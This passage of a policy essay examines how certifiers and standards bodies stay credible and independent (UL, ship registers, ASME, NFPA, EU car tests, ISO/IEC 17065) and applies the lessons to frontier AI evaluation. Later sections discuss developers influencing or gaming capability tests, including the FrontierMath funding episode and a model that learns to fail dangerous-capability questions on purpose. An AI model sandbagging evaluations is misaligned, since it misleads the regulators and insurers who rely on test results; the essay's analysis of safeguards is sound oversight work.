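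Ship classification also began with people who stood to lose money. In 1760 underwriters and merchants who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to register ships. From 1764 the society graded each vessel's condition in its book, so that an underwriter could price a voyage without inspecting the ship. Bureau Veritas, founded in Antwerp in 1828, and Det Norske Veritas, founded in Norway in 1864, came out of marine insurance too.

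In the late 1790s the London society changed its rules in a way that favoured ships built on the Thames. Shipowners objected and started their own register in 1799. The two registers competed until both were close to bankruptcy, and in 1834 they merged into what is now Lloyd's Register, under a committee with equal numbers of underwriters, merchants and shipowners. The insurers' criteria had arguably been the biased ones, and including the companies under inspection made them fairer because neither side could write the rules alone.

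Shipowners came to pay for the surveys and to choose the classification society that carried them out. The weakness of this arrangement became widely known in December 1999, when the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and covered the coast in oil. The ship had moved from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA the year before. French courts convicted RINA for its part in the pollution, and the country's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. Some oil companies that charter tankers had already stopped relying on the certificate alone, and since 1993 they have shared reports from their own inspections.

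### When the label was wrong

A circuit breaker cuts the power when a circuit carries too much current, which keeps the wiring from overheating. Federal Pacific Electric sold its Stab-Lok breakers for American homes with UL's label. In June 1980 Reliance Electric, which had bought the company a year earlier, told the US consumer safety regulator that many of the breakers did not fully comply with UL's requirements. The regulator confirmed through its own testing that the breakers failed some calibration tests, which check that a breaker carries its rated current and trips within set times under an overload.

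In a financial report for 1982, reproduced in InspectAPedia's *FPE Fraud SEC Report*, Reliance alleged that Federal Pacific had obtained its UL listings by deception for many years. Reliance was in litigation over its purchase of the company, so it had good reason to portray itself as the victim of a fraud. But a New Jersey court reached a similar conclusion in 2002. It ruled that Federal Pacific knowingly sold breakers with labels falsely claiming that they had been tested to UL's standards, according to InspectAPedia's *FPE Stab Lok Summary*, which quotes the ruling. *New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud* (2005), published by ASHI, a society of home inspectors, cites a court notice stating that Federal Pacific cheated during testing to obtain UL's approval.

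None of these accounts accuses UL of taking part. But UL designed its factory inspections to catch products that fell short of the approved sample, and it seems to have missed this for years. Reliance reported the problem to the government after it bought Federal Pacific. The authorised history says no UL executive ever "sold the UL Mark for a briefcase of money", but Federal Pacific didn't need to bribe anyone as long as the tests came out right when UL was looking.

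The danger posed by the breakers is still disputed. Reliance argued that they tripped reliably at most overloads, and that where they might not, the current was too low to heat household wiring dangerously. CPSC (1983) had too little data to accept or refute this. It estimated that finding out would cost several million dollars, out of that year's $34 million budget, and closed the investigation. In 2011 it added a note to the old press release, warning readers that it had never determined whether the breakers were safe. So the case proves that UL's label was false for a widely used safety device, but not how many people were hurt as a result.

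UL later faced other complaints about certified halogen lamps, sprinklers, smoke detectors and toasters. UL says it worked with its critics, including the consumer safety regulator, and revised its recommendations to everyone's satisfaction. At least one accusation was wrong. When a Canadian news programme claimed in 2000 that certified smoke alarms did not meet the standard, UL's Canadian affiliate ran 192 tests on 11 models in front of outside observers, and all of them passed.

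### Which mechanisms did the work?

Five features of these histories could explain why people trusted the certificates. All three had most of them in some form.

| Mechanism | Underwriters Laboratories | German boiler associations | Ship classification societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relying party with money at stake | Fire insurers, strongest in the early decades | The owners themselves, through shared insurance | Marine insurers, later also charterers |
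| Many clients, none indispensable | Yes, tens of thousands by 2000 | More than 20 founding members | Many owners, but free to change society |
| Inspection after certification | Yes, with factory visits from 1906 | Yes, the main purpose | Yes, periodic surveys |
| A mark that can be withdrawn | Yes | Probably, by refusing insurance | Yes, but the owner can apply elsewhere |
| Public oversight | Little before the 1970s | States accepted the inspections | Port inspections and, after Erika, the courts |

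The best explanation for their credibility is that someone who relied on the certification had money at stake. This was true from the beginning in all three cases, before any of the bodies had a reputation to protect. But this protection covers only the losses that the relying party pays for. It did not cover asbestos, and it does not cover anything an insurer can exclude from its policies or recover through higher premiums. The relying party also needs some power over the verdict, as the insurers on UL's councils had. Tanker charterers had a lot to lose but no say in the classification, and they sent their own inspectors.

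A tester with many clients can still feel pressure to be easy to deal with if it also has many rivals. UL had 61,869 client manufacturers in 2000 and revenue of $351.5 million in 1997, or less than $6,000 per manufacturer, so it could afford to lose almost any of them. (The years don't match, and the average hides some very large clients.) But when UL had almost no competitors, a client who left had nowhere else to go, and that may have protected its engineers more than the number of clients did. Shipping partly supports this. Classification societies also have many clients, but owners' freedom to move between societies has been a recurring problem.

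Factory inspections found real faults, as the manufacturer with twelve plants discovered. But the Federal Pacific case shows that they work better on careless manufacturers than on dishonest ones, who can prepare for the visit if they have a copy of the inspector's handbook.

The threat to withdraw a mark works only if buyers care about it. They evidently did by 1922, when an auctioneer in Brooklyn sold a case of electrical receptacles as approved. When the buyer discovered that they were not on UL's list, the auctioneer had to sell them again, and the price fell from ten dollars a hundred to four. Brearley tells the story to flatter UL, but the drop in price is a fair measure of what a manufacturer stood to lose. The mark was later valuable enough to counterfeit, and in 1997 US customs officers seized more than two million products with forged UL marks. Federal Pacific did eventually lose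 its listing, if the reading of Reliance's accounts in *Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok Historic Dates*, a chronology on an electricians' forum, is correct. By then its breakers had already been installed in people's homes.

Public oversight can't explain UL's early reputation, because there was so little of it. The federal workplace safety agency dates from 1970 and the consumer safety regulator from 1972. These agencies were useful for dealing with failures the private system had missed, but the Federal Pacific investigation shows how quickly a small agency can run out of money for that work.

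Three histories are too few to show how much each mechanism contributed, especially since the mechanisms tended to appear together. All three are also histories of bodies that survived. The authorised history mentions one that did not, the Wire Inspection Bureau. Government investigators found evidence of price fixing there in 1912, and UL took over its inspections. A fair test would need many more such failures, to see whether they lacked the features the survivors had.

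Credibility is also an unreliable guide to how well these bodies test. UL's reputation survived the Federal Pacific affair with little visible damage. Most buyers never learn that a breaker failed to trip, or that a certified product caused a particular fire, so a certifier can keep a good reputation despite a lot of bad testing.

### Did certification make products safer?

Brearley thought it "well within the truth" that UL's work saved thousands of lives a year. This looks like a guess, since no one could have counted the fires that did not happen. In the same decades, cities also adopted building codes, engineers improved wiring and insurers rewarded owners who installed sprinklers. Many of those codes drew on UL's data, which makes it even harder to isolate UL's contribution.

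It is also hard to separate the effect of a standard from the effect of the outside check. The fall in hair dryer deaths is strong evidence that UL's requirement worked, but it doesn't show how many more people would have died if manufacturers had followed the same standard and certified their own dryers.

The evidence for the value of outside testing is thinner and mostly indirect. About half the products that manufacturers sent to UL in its early years did not pass, and inspectors found factories ignoring their owners' specifications. Without outside testing, manufacturers would evidently have sold many products that fell short of the standard. This evidence doesn't show whether those products would have killed people, and the regulator lacked the money to answer that question for the Federal Pacific breakers.

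Refusing a label did not keep a product off the market either. Electric irons became very popular after 1912, although early models often started fires. Wernick reports that UL would not list a flatiron until 1926, when it tested one with automatic temperature control, so people bought unlisted irons for fourteen years. UL was right to refuse them, but its refusal protected households only if an insurer, a shop or a building inspector acted on it.

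## How can criteria be kept from favouring a company that helped write them?

UL gave manufacturers a vote on the standards for their own products under drafting rules that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) sets for many American standards. ANSI accredits the organisations that draft standards and approves the results as American National Standards. Its rules work fairly well at stopping one company from shutting out its rivals. They are much less effective at preventing lax requirements that suit a whole industry, and even a scrupulous tester cannot make up for those.

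### What the drafting rules require

ANSI (2025) gives anyone with a "direct and material interest" in a standard the right to state a position, have the drafting committee consider it, and appeal. It forbids undue financial barriers and does not let a standards body reserve votes for its own members or unreasonably restrict votes based on technical qualifications. Without the rule on qualifications, manufacturers that employ most of the experts could argue that nobody else was qualified to vote.

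The best-known rule limits any single interest group to a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard. The current text is less strict, describing one third as what the limit has "historically" been and saying only that the process "should" have a balance of interests. Unless ANSI has approved another formula for it, a committee that misses the target must try to recruit from the missing groups, but the rule doesn't require it to pause work until they join.

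UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), which publishes the hair dryer standard, has a looser limit. According to notes on its June 2025 procedures, it allows any one group up to 50 per cent of the seats on a committee but aims for 33 per cent (ULSE, 2025). Manufacturers could therefore fill half the seats on the committee for their own product.

The difference affects who can win a vote. In ANSI's example of consensus, a majority of members must return a ballot, and two thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. On a committee of 24 where everyone votes, a text needs 16 votes. Eight manufacturers would need support from eight of the other 16 members. Twelve manufacturers would need only four of the other 12, and could block any text on their own.

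Even the stricter limit can fail when turnout is low. If only 13 of the 24 members return a ballot and one of them abstains, eight votes are enough to adopt a text, so a bloc holding exactly a third of the seats could adopt its own. This is a practical worry because a manufacturer can pay an engineer to follow a standard for years, while a consumer group often can't, even when financial barriers to joining have been removed.

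Someone also has to assign each member to a group. ANSI tells standards bodies to consider at least producers, users and a general interest category, and forbids them to invent categories to get round the balance requirement. Committees usually classify members by their employer or sponsor, so an academic whose participation a manufacturer funds would normally count as a producer.

Limiting AI companies to a third of a committee's seats would be a poor safeguard for frontier AI. So few companies build the models that they might never reach the limit, and they could still get the criteria they want by knowing more than everyone else. ANSI's separate rule against dominance covers "superior leverage" as well as numbers, but ANSI requires no test for dominance unless someone complains in writing.

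*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces the idea of balance to 1898, when the new International Association for Testing Materials decided to divide its committees almost equally between producers and consumers. The early standards bodies could not force anyone to comply, so they needed buyers to accept their standards.

More than a century later, Baron and colleagues still find no generally accepted definition of balance. The International Organization for Standardization told its national members in 2019 not to use quotas, saying that industries differ too much for a general rule. The case for a numerical limit seems stronger for safety standards than for the compatibility standards that Baron and colleagues mostly discuss. A buyer soon notices when a plug doesn't fit the socket, but may never learn that a committee left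 out a hazard. Baron and colleagues also cite a survey in which 89 per cent of stakeholders wanted standards bodies to ensure balance when considering significant policy changes, which shows that the idea is popular but not whether balanced committees write safer standards.

Public comment may do more to expose a biased clause than counting committee seats. Standards bodies must announce their drafts, consider written objections, and tell each objector what they decided and why. If they make a substantive change, they must list it for comment again. They must also show committee members any unresolved objections, and members may then change their votes. If a company persuaded a committee to drop a hazard late in the drafting, the change would have to be listed for public comment.

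An objector who loses can appeal, but ANSI guarantees appeals only on procedure, which includes whether the committee gave a technical issue a fair hearing. An objector who got a fair hearing but still thinks a threshold is dangerously low has no guaranteed right to argue the point again before another body, although a standards developer may choose to allow it.

Federal agencies rely on similar principles when they adopt private standards under Circular A-119, a White House budget office policy revised in 2016 (OMB, 2016). *Alternatives to LEED*, in the trade magazine Walls & Ceilings, lists openness, balance, due process and appeals among the circular's minimum requirements, and quotes a definition of due process that includes "full access to the views and objections of other participants".

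According to ASTM, itself a large standards body, the circular also encourages agencies to consider whether a standard is technically good enough, whether it sets a performance requirement, and whether its publisher keeps it up to date. An agency can therefore reject a standard that followed every procedural rule, if its staff can recognise a bad one. The government itself drafted the review framework under Executive Order 14409, so ANSI's rules did not govern it, and outsiders have never seen the three companies' edits.

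### A competitor on the boiler committee

A heating boiler that runs short of water can explode, so it needs a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for these cutoffs for decades when a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that wrote and interpreted the section on cutoffs. The Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how he used the position. James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time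 delay satisfied the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

ASME's staff followed their normal routine and passed the letter to Hardin, who then answered a question he had helped write. His answer condemned time delays, and he treated it as "unofficial", which meant he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking whether it was right, and McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to warn customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

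The code required the device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. It did not prohibit delays, and the appeal judges pointed out that a delayed cutoff mounted high enough would meet the requirement. The written criterion was fair to Hydrolevel, but James and Hardin used their authority to interpret it unfairly. Balancing the seats on the subcommittee wouldn't have stopped the letter, because Hardin could answer alone.

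After Hydrolevel complained, the full committee wrote to the company in June 1972, saying that the code was not meant to prohibit time delays. But the committee also confirmed the intent of Hardin's answer and added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel still struggled to sell its device.

Hardin's job complicates the last section's explanation of why people trusted UL. He was an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler, a boiler insurer, and insurers are supposed to want accurate tests. But according to Justice Powell's dissent, the conglomerate ITT owned both Hartford Steam Boiler and the manufacturer McDonnell & Miller. Giving an insurer a committee seat is a weaker safeguard if the insurer and the manufacturer have the same owner.

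The Supreme Court also quoted a 1973 memo in which a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because he was good at persuading code writers to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and linked it to a market share of more than 70 per cent. He may well have exaggerated James's achievements to help him keep his job, but the memo leaves little doubt that the company wanted James to use his seat to favour its products.

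ASME investigated after the Wall Street Journal wrote about the affair, and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's part in the letter, which became public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets for salvage value, except the lawsuit.

The Supreme Court decided, by six votes to three, that ASME was liable under antitrust law because Hardin had acted with its apparent authority, whether or not he meant to benefit ASME. The majority reasoned that a standards body liable only for conduct it had approved would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing.

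Powell objected that the rule was too harsh on a non-profit society that received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about its boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had led to a judgment of more than $7 million, though the appeal court ordered a new calculation of the damages. His worry is reasonable, since a society that fears ruin may stop answering questions. ASME's cheaper solution was to publish its replies to technical questions, and the review led it to correct a few. Publication would probably have stopped Hardin's letter too, because anyone who understood boilers could see the flaw in it.

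The majority in *Hydrolevel* noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety. A company that honestly argues for a requirement its rivals can't meet may be right, and the ruling doesn't make that argument unlawful.

### A packed meeting

The second case concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes and many states and cities write into their own laws. In 1978 a company called Indian Head asked the NFPA to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, which would compete with steel tubing. The responsible panel agreed in December 1979, but the proposal still needed the approval of the members who attended the NFPA's 1980 annual meeting.

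Steel companies agreed to fill the meeting with new members. The FTC's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* describes how one of them, Allied Tube & Conduit, paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including its own employees and sales agents. The proposal lost by four votes. Indian Head appealed within the association and lost, because the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them.

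A jury found that packing the meeting had subverted the consensus process and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million. The trial judge overturned the verdict. He reasoned that influencing the association was like petitioning a legislature because so many governments adopted the code. Antitrust law allows such petitioning even when the petitioner wants to harm competitors.

The higher courts disagreed. Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* records a seven-to-two Supreme Court vote in June 1988. According to the case summary in LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a company with an economic interest has no immunity for conspiring to influence a private standards body if the harm to competition results directly from the private action, even if governments widely adopt the standards.

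Companies may still argue for the criteria they want. The FTC accepted in its brief that giving a committee accurate technical information about a rival's safety problems would generally be lawful. If the steel companies had persuaded the existing members with good evidence that plastic tubing was dangerous, they would probably have kept it out of the code legally.

NFPA's current rules would make the same tactic harder. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas* reports that only people who have been members for 180 days can vote. The steel companies signed up their recruits just before the meeting, so this rule would have stopped those recruits from voting. NFPA (2024) also told members at that year's technical meeting that their votes were only recommendations to its standards council. A company could still recruit early, but it would have to spend the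 money before it knew what the panel would decide.

Both lawsuits began with a competitor that had lost sales because someone had made the criteria too strict for its product. Criteria that are too lax usually harm customers or bystanders, who don't know that a committee left out a test. The company's rivals have little reason to sue over a lenient requirement that also benefits them. Antitrust law therefore does little about leniency, the kind of bias that matters most for safety.

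Antitrust law offers even less protection against favouritism when the government writes the criteria. *Allied Tube* concerned a private association and did not limit the right to petition the government. Companies that jointly send edits to the White House probably take a much smaller legal risk than companies that jointly take over a private committee.

### An honest test of the wrong thing

Until 2017, every new car model sold in the European Union got its official carbon dioxide figure from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. Governments used the results to set car taxes and to check whether manufacturers met their emissions targets.

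The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, compared these figures with what cars emitted in normal use. Its annual series, *From Laboratory to Road*, collected fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and motoring magazines, eventually for more than a million cars. Burning a litre of a given fuel releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so the ICCT could use the records to estimate emissions without measuring them at the exhaust pipe.

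For cars new in 2001, real emissions were about 8 per cent above the official figure. Successive editions put the gap at 38 per cent for cars new in 2013, 40 per cent for 2014, 42 per cent for 2015 and 2016, and 39 per cent for 2017. A car officially rated at 120 grams per kilometre would have emitted about 130 grams if new in 2001 and 167 grams if new in 2017.

Drivers can't have changed their habits enough to explain this. Manufacturers had learned to get lower figures from the test. They could start it with a fully charged battery, choose a favourable temperature within the permitted range, and prepare the car so that it rolled more easily than the ones they sold. They could also declare a figure up to 4 per cent below the measured one. The rules allowed all this, unlike Volkswagen's illegal software, which concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. So even an honest laboratory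 that followed the procedure exactly could report a figure that was far too low.

This evidence doesn't prove that carmakers wrote the loopholes for their own benefit. The urban part of the cycle dates from about 1970, when governments wanted to measure pollutants such as carbon monoxide and few people were thinking about carbon dioxide. But the test suited manufacturers better each year, and they had little reason to ask for a harder one.

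A replacement, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure, applied to new models from September 2017 and to almost all new cars a year later. It lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 kilometres, with higher speeds and harder acceleration. It also has stricter rules on temperature and battery charge, and accounts for the weight of optional equipment. Using records from German drivers, ICCT found that the gap fell to about 8 per cent for cars new in 2018 but widened to about 14 per cent for those new in 2022.

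Carmakers took part in the United Nations working group that drafted the new procedure, and the procedure was still much better than the old one. So getting better criteria didn't require keeping companies out of the drafting. It probably helped that ICCT had spent years publishing the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption, which made it hard to argue that the old test was fine. The gap began to widen again once manufacturers had time to learn the new procedure.

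The EU has since made this kind of comparison official. New cars record their own fuel consumption, and the European Commission collects the data. In the first results, published in 2024, real emissions from petrol and diesel cars were about a fifth above the official figures. This comparison checks the criteria themselves, which repeating the laboratory tests could not do. It works because cars burn fuel every day and someone can measure how much. Checking whether an AI safety test predicts disasters in the same way would mean waiting for a run of them to happen, which nobody can do.

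### Removing the tests that would find the problem

A company can skew results in its favour by influencing the list of tests, without influencing the tester. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts have ten plausible tests for a dangerous capability, and three of them would flag a particular model. The tester picks five of the ten at random and runs each one honestly.

The tester will miss the danger only if all five chosen tests come from the seven that would not flag the model. There are 21 ways to choose five tests from those seven and 252 ways to choose five from all ten, so the chance of detection is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7 per cent.

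Suppose the company helps write the criteria. Before the draw, it objects that some of the tests that would flag a problem are unrealistic or too expensive, and the committee removes them.

| Flagging tests removed | Tests left | Ways to draw five | Draws that miss the danger | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 252 | 21 | 91.7% |
| One | 9 | 126 | 21 | 83.3% |
| Two | 8 | 56 | 21 | 62.5% |
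| Three | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0% |

The first successful objection reduces the chance of detection by about eight percentage points, and the third by more than sixty. A committee might reasonably accept each objection without noticing that together they had made the danger undetectable. The tester would then truthfully report that the model had passed all five tests.

Removing tests helps the company only if it can predict which ones its model will fail, either because it has already run them or because it understands the model well enough to guess. If it removed three tests at random, the chance of detection would stay at 91.7 per cent, because five tests drawn at random from the remaining seven would still be a random five from the original ten.

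This suggests two ways to fix the arrangement while still letting the company object. The committee could hear the company's objections before the company has had a chance to try the tests, or the tester could keep the right to run tests that are not on the agreed list. In the worst case, the company has removed all three tests that would detect the danger. The tester has then not drawn five tests, those three and two that would not detect it. One extra test chosen at random from the five would detect the danger 60 per cent of the time. Two would detect it 90 per cent of the time, almost as often as if the company had never objected.

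### Tests the company has not seen

AI companies often influence the tests of their models without sitting on any committee. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) criticises companies and governments for talking about AI evaluations as if they were formal standards. A formal standard is supposed to come from a consensus of experts in the relevant subject, usually through a recognised body. Many AI evaluations come from the companies that sell the models, which also use the results as marketing. Abdu and Jacobs add that these companies are experts in AI, but not necessarily in everything they claim to measure, such as privacy or child safety.

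The FrontierMath benchmark shows how much access a company can have to a test that looks independent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released this set of original, extremely difficult mathematics problems in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, while no earlier model had solved more than about 2 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project.

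More details came out in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. It had the problems and most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this earlier and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems.

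There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. That doesn't prove the December figure was false, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably let its version use more computing power, and the two evaluations used different sets of problems. But OpenAI's funding and access gave people reason to wonder whether the December figure was sound.

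A developer that has seen a test can benefit from it without training on the answers, and may not regard this as cheating. It can compare several versions of a model on the problems and announce the best score, or focus its general training on the kinds of problem the benchmark contains.

Epoch's main safeguard was a holdout set of problems whose solutions it kept private. It set aside about 50 for the original benchmark. When it added a harder tier in 2025, again with OpenAI's funding, it held back 20 of the 50 new problems. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on the rest, Epoch can suspect that access helped. Epoch also now states who paid for the benchmark and what they can see.

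Keeping only the solutions secret offers weak protection, since a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the questions too is safer, but this is difficult when the tester has to send them to a model on the company's own computers. The tester then needs either a reliable promise that the company will not record the questions, or a copy of the model running somewhere the company can't see.

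OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath, but a company may want a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities. The tester would then have to show that the model can't do the task and hasn't just learned to fail those particular questions. New questions help with this too, because a model that has learned to fail familiar questions may still answer others that need the same skill.

A drawback of secret tests is that fewer people can find a badly worded question or a wrong answer key, and a company that fails can't easily tell whether it deserved to. A tester can reduce the problem by having outside experts check the questions beforehand and by publishing retired questions. The tester then has to keep writing new ones, which is expensive when each one needs a specialist.

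### Extra tests, published reasons and fixed revisions

A tester who is allowed to go beyond the criteria can catch some of what they miss, as the two extra tests did in the illustration. Companies can fairly object that they need to know in advance what they must satisfy, and that a tester who keeps adding tests will eventually find something wrong with a safe product. If each test wrongly flags a safe model 5 per cent of the time (another invented figure), and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one test flags it is 23 per cent with five tests and 30 per cent with seven.

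One sensible compromise is to run the extra tests without counting them towards whether the model passes. The tester would decide whether the model met the agreed criteria and separately report anything else it found to whoever relies on the result. The company would know what it had to do to pass, and an insurer or regulator would still learn of dangers the criteria had missed. The next drafting committee could also use these reports to see which agreed tests were failing to find problems.

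The most useful protection for thresholds is to have the committee publish its reasons for choosing them. If it chose 20 rather than 10 because 20 is the level at which an attacker could do serious damage, other experts can check that claim. If it chose 20 only because nobody in the industry can currently meet 10, readers will learn that the limit reflects what companies can do rather than what is safe. That might still be an acceptable reason, but the committee should have to give it.

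ANSI's rules require a committee to give reasons for rejecting an objection, but not to justify a threshold that nobody challenges. For AI, a committee's justification for a threshold would also need to identify which evidence came from the companies, because outsiders often can't reproduce it. Even when the tests have to stay secret, the committee can usually say what harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

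Criteria that were fair at first can become easy to satisfy, so they need to be revised. NFPA revises its electrical code every three years, so a company that loses a vote can return with better evidence. ANSI also lets standards bodies keep a standard open for comment at all times. ANSI's 2024 rule changes included an option to extend a maintenance period to ten years, which ULSE left out of its procedures while ANSI considered the matter further. Ten years may be tolerable for a product such as a door hinge, but it is much too long for frontier AI, where developers release new models several times a year.

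A revision is more likely to find that a requirement is too lenient if people who had no part in the first draft lead it, with the companies supplying evidence and commenting in public. The companies that helped write the requirement will have designed their products around it, and the experts who drafted it may not want to admit a mistake. Outside pressure came before the improvements to both the hair dryer standard and the car test.

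Finding enough independent people who understand the subject is difficult. Many of those best qualified to revise a test for frontier models work for the companies that make them, used to work there, or depend on those companies for access. ANSI's rules on disclosing employers and sponsors would at least identify these ties, but they wouldn't increase the number of independent experts. A body that wants outsiders to revise its criteria may therefore have to pay for their time and give them access to the models.

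## What keeps a tester independent of the company it tests?

Even when the criteria are fair, the company usually chooses and pays the tester that applies them. Established rules restrict other ties between the two, such as ownership, shared staff and paid advice, as well as pressure on individual employees. They place duties on the tester, and a few also govern the company's dealings with the tester. None of them stops a company from seeking certification against criteria it helped write.

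The rules have also failed to do their job. A German certifier had no stake in a French breast implant manufacturer, but for years it didn't notice that the manufacturer was using unapproved silicone. In the United States, Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other.

### What a product certifier must do

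ISO/IEC 17065 is the main international standard for organisations that certify products. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), issued by an international scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the requirements of the 2012 edition clause by clause. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), is taking comments on the final draft of a new edition until 28 October.

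Neither the certifier nor any company it controls may design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies. The certifier also may not sell consultancy to its clients. It can tell a kettle manufacturer that the handle gets too hot, but it can't design a cooler handle and then certify the kettle. Anyone who has advised on a product may not review it or decide on its certification for a set period, often two years.

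Consultancy has a narrow meaning here. European Accreditation's *Question 48.14 Management of CB's impartiality* (2024) confirms that a certifier may advise a client in fields it does not certify. A certifier could therefore earn far more from advising a company than from certifying its products, and so have a good reason to keep that company happy. The certifier would have to treat that income as a possible risk to its impartiality, but it would make the first assessment of that risk itself.

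The ban on making products also doesn't cover a separate company with ties to the certifier, such as one with the same owner. If such a company makes the product, the certifier's managers, reviewers and decision-makers must take no part in that company's business, and that company's staff must take no part in the certification decision. A shared owner would still have an interest in both companies.

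At least one person at the certifier who took no part in the testing must review the results, and someone who also took no part must decide whether to certify. This helps when an engineer has become too friendly with a client, but much less when the certifier itself is afraid of losing the client, because the engineer and the reviewer have the same employer.

The standard therefore also requires an outside check, which it calls a "mechanism for safeguarding impartiality". In practice this is often a committee. No single interest may dominate it, and the certifier's own staff count as one interest. The committee must have access to all the information it needs. If the certifier's managers ignore its advice, it can go to the authorities or the accreditation body, but it must protect the client's confidential information.

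The modern committee is a weaker safeguard than the councils at Underwriters Laboratories a century ago, which were dominated by insurers and had to approve a product before it got the label. It advises on policy and doesn't have to approve individual products. Clients and manufacturers can also sit on it, and one representative of each interest may be enough. A consumer group's only delegate would need unusual persistence to discover that the certifier was being lenient with an important client.

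### Who checks the certifier?

According to BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products processes and services* (2012), accreditation bodies and governments can use ISO/IEC 17065 to judge a certifier. ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation bodies, which may not sell the kind of testing or certification they accredit, or advise the organisations they assess. The people who decide on accreditation must not have carried out the assessment. Assessors return at least every two years, and an accreditation cycle lasts no more than five. They examine files and can watch a certifier's staff at work.

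In the European Union, each country has a single national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with other countries' bodies. American certifiers can choose among several accreditation bodies. The European system makes it harder to shop for a lenient accreditor, but it also means nobody else is likely to notice if the national body does its job badly.

Accreditation bodies usually depend on fees from the organisations they oversee, so they have the same conflict of interest as a tester paid by the company it tests. A government can reduce this conflict by setting the fee in advance. The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, charges laboratories for the hours its staff spend on a review, plus travel, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*. A laboratory must pay the estimated cost before an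 audit begins, and OSHA can start to withdraw recognition from one that doesn't. The laboratory therefore can't negotiate the price or punish a strict auditor by paying late.

Accreditation assessors are good at finding untrained staff, uncalibrated instruments and missing paperwork. They are less likely to discover that a certifier with tidy procedures has missed a fraud, because they look mainly at how the certifier works and check only a sample of its cases.

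### How independent is "completely independent"?

American workplace law is stricter, at least as written. A federal regulation, 29 CFR 1910.7, requires a recognised testing laboratory, such as UL or Intertek, to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors of the equipment it tests, and of employers who must use tested equipment.

OSHA has always read this as allowing the manufacturer some role. In *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995), it explained that the manufacturer could run the tests, but an organisation financially independent of the manufacturer had to do the analysis and decide whether the product complied. The laboratory first had to spend some time watching the tests and repeating them on its own premises. After that, it had to visit the manufacturer every year and retest random samples.

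The notice made an exception for equipment used in hazardous places, such as areas with explosive gas. Laboratories could not accept a manufacturer's own test data for these products, because many of the tests were complex and involved subjective analysis. This exception seems right. A manufacturer's measurement of leakage current is fairly safe to use, because anyone with another sample and a meter can check it. When the result depends on someone's judgement, as it does in many tests of AI models, repeating the test may only produce a second opinion.

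Ownership was much harder to handle. In May 2005 a subsidiary of Bureau Veritas bought Curtis-Straus, a small testing laboratory in Massachusetts. Wendel, a French investment company, owned most of Bureau Veritas and part of Legrand, a large manufacturer of electrical products. Under its policy at the time, OSHA presumed that a laboratory was under improper pressure if a manufacturer, or a manufacturer's major owner, held more than 2 per cent of the laboratory.

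OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014) describes the long argument that followed. Curtis-Straus claimed that Wendel's influence was remote, that it had firewalls and a compliance committee, and that nobody had reason to suspect "a complex international conspiracy". OSHA replied that a majority owner can change a subsidiary's leaders and policies, or sell it, whether or not it interferes from day to day. Wendel might want Curtis-Straus to pass Legrand's products or fail those of Legrand's competitors.

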